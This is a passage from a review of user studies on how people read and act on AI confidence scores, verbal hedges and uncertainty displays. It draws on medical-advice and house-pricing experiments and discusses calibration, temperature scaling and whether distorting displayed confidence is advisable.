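Even an accurate confidence score can mislead someone who misunderstands what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and the users explained confidence in several incompatible ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings in a single interview.

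How a doctor interprets "85% confident" can affect whether she checks a diagnosis. She has a reason to check if she takes it to mean that the diagnosis has a 15% chance of being wrong, but a reason not to if she thinks it means that someone has already checked.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. For health or medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, and looking for more information online was among the most common.

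In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Most versions indicated high or low confidence with a word, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about what sources agreed on, and the others showed only source icons or no indicator. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advising people to water a snake plant every day or giving a starting dose five times too high.

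| Among people who saw a confidence level | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

Both gaps are tiny. People rated answers marked as low confidence well above the middle of the scale, which suggests that they gave the warning little weight. Of all the indicators, trust was lowest with percentages and highest with word labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence level, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right.

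Warren and colleagues argue that chatbots should state their confidence conservatively, because confident wrong answers reduce trust more than hesitant right ones. But these answers differ in both correctness and confidence, and most of the difference in trust comes from correctness. The extra effect of combining high confidence with a wrong answer was statistically significant but very small. Understating confidence also has a drawback, since Fregosi and colleagues found that people ignored correct advice when it came with low confidence.

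The experiment measured people's impressions but not their decisions, and someone who rates an answer 3.6 out of 5 might still look up the dose before taking the drug. Several of the researchers did the work at Meta, which offers one of the chatbots covered by the survey, though their results are not especially favorable to such indicators.

### Learning to correct a misleading signal

People who use a system every day can learn that its confidence is too high and adjust for it. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw moving coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour was more numerous and its confidence in that claim. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out the answer. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence was informative.

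The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was about right for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For a fourth group it was reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Someone who knew how to interpret its confidence could have judged 97% of the cases correctly.

| Confidence | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
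| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, the groups shown confidence that was too high or too low did as well as the standard group. The group shown the reversed signal had much more difficulty, and 44% of its participants failed to get above 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers model the learning with the log-odds that also describe how people distort probabilities. If the AI states a confidence c, the person believes it is right with probability v, where

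log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

b is a person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. The average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and so read a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 10% as 29%.

After each round, b and w both shift in proportion to the error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus v. Suppose the AI states 90% and is wrong. The person believed 89%, so the error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.1, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the person reads the next 90% as 83%. In the reversed group, successful learners ended with an average w of −2.15, so they treated higher stated confidence as a sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong. The others ended with w near zero, so they had learned only to ignore the stated confidence.

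This is encouraging for a network that is consistently overconfident, but developers can correct that error with temperature scaling, so users don't need to make 50 judgements first. Participants also learned the correct answer within seconds, while a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never get one. If the network is overconfident only on scans from the old machine, she has to learn two corrections, each from fewer cases. Experience doesn't help when the confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

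### Whether calibration is the right target

If people misread probabilities in a predictable way, developers could in principle distort the display to compensate. A reader who shrinks log-odds to 0.6 of their true size, as in the earlier example of probability distortion, reads a displayed 80% as about 70%. To make her believe 80%, the display would have to show 91%. Fregosi and colleagues report that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found a similar effect, in which making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's accuracy.

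Fregosi and colleagues object that such distortion is risky where mistakes are serious, because confident wrong advice misled many of their participants. Li and Steyvers found that people adjust how they read a signal as they gain experience, so a distortion that suits new users would be wrong for experienced ones. Doctors may also compare the displayed 91% with the hospital's records, find that only 80% of those patients have cancer, and stop believing the number.

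A deeper problem arises because the doctor has information of her own about each patient. Suppose the network gives some patients a 0.40 probability of cancer and others 0.60, and the doctor finds half the scans in each group suspicious:

| Network's probability | Cancer rate, suspicious scans | Cancer rate, other scans | Cancer rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 55% | 60% |

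The network is calibrated, but the doctor should worry more about a suspicious-looking scan with a predicted probability of 0.40 than about one with 0.60. This could happen if the 0.60 predictions already reflected a ragged edge that the 0.40 predictions missed, so that her suspicion adds much more information to the 0.40 predictions. A doctor who sensibly treats a higher probability as more worrying would rank these patients in the wrong order.

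This problem means that calibration alone is not enough for users. Developers can look for the problem by having doctors record their impressions before they see the network's answer, then checking calibration separately for scans the doctors found suspicious and scans they did not, much as they would for scans from two different scanners. Calibration is also not strictly necessary, because people who get prompt feedback can correct a consistent bias. It is still a sensible default, since a calibrated probability means the same thing to every reader and anyone with outcome data can check it.

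### Doubt in a chatbot's answers

Kim and colleagues studied how people respond when a language model says it is unsure. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model, which answered four of the eight questions correctly. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

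| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly raised accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups when they were compared directly, so this doesn't establish that first-person wording works better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system but didn't change their beliefs about its competence and honesty, so behaviour again changed without a matching change in trust.

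The random hedges probably helped by sending people to other sources. In the first-person group, 34% of participants reported using their own internet search for hedged answers, compared with 23% for the other answers. Because the system was wrong half the time, almost any prompt to check its answers was useful. Participants who had no AI did best of all the groups.

The effect might reverse with a better system. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If the size of these changes stayed the same, random hedges would help only when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would lower people's accuracy by about two percentage points. These comparisons were exploratory, so the threshold is rough, but they show clearly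 enough that random hedges become less helpful, and eventually harmful, as the AI gets more accurate.

(Poelitz and colleagues summarise this experiment as finding lower reliance without better accuracy. The figures that Kim and colleagues report show an improvement.)

A single hedge at the start of a long answer may be too coarse, because the answer can be right in one part and wrong in another. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared displays with different levels of detail. They used similar medical questions and split 192 participants into four equal groups. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. A third saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red, based on the token probabilities. The fourth saw no information about uncertainty. The AI was again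 right on half the questions.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was right half the time, the gains and losses cancelled out. Token probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is, so a confidently worded mistake may have few highlighted words, and readers could take the lack of red as a sign that it is correct.

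By contrast, people who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web less often (for 25% of questions, against 34% without any uncertainty display) and were more likely to say they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. If so, their judgement should have been at least as good as a search, but there is no sign that it improved their answers. People who study a detailed account of the AI's uncertainty may instead feel that they have already checked the answer.

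Besides showing different amounts of detail, the three displays used different methods of estimating uncertainty and different kinds of picture, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers defend this design as realistic because developers use different methods at each level of detail. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in accuracy.

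### Saying where the uncertainty comes from

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. Holstein and colleagues used house prices to test whether people treat them differently. A tutorial first introduced participants to either "data uncertainty" or "knowledge uncertainty", and only those who passed a comprehension test could continue. They then estimated a house's price, saw an AI's interval for it and could revise their estimate.

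In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses with advice from an AI, whose uncertainty was given one of the two labels. People gave the advice less weight as the interval grew wider. The label made no detectable difference. Wide intervals may have reduced the advice's weight more when the uncertainty was labeled as the AI's lack of knowledge, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

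The second experiment had another 80 people and used 16 homes. It compared a plain interval with an interval that came with separate ratings for both kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The average weight of advice was 0.48 with the plain interval and 0.45 with the separate ratings, again not a significant difference. Among people who saw the ratings, the average fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The two kinds of uncertainty had about the same effect at any given level.

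Separate ratings seemed to make people reject the advice outright more often when uncertainty was high. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as more critical evaluation. Rejecting the advice is an improvement only if it was worse than people's own estimates, which the weight of advice doesn't measure.

In both experiments, people also changed their estimates much less when their first estimate already lay inside the AI's interval. Suppose a doctor measures a tumour at 9 mm and the network gives an interval of 8 to 20 mm, centred on 14 mm. She may take this as confirmation and keep her measurement, although a tumour that small is unlikely according to the network's prediction. Wider intervals are more likely to include her measurement, so a very uncertain prediction could make her more confident in it.

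Doctors may still find it useful to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, even though the experiment found no difference between them. The participants could only move their estimate towards the advice or leave it alone, and total uncertainty may be most of what matters for that choice. A doctor can also order a sharper scan for patient A, for whom all four models predict 0.5, or read patient B's scan herself because the models' predictions differ. An experiment that offered those choices and counted how often people picked the right one would be a fairer test of whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty is worthwhile.
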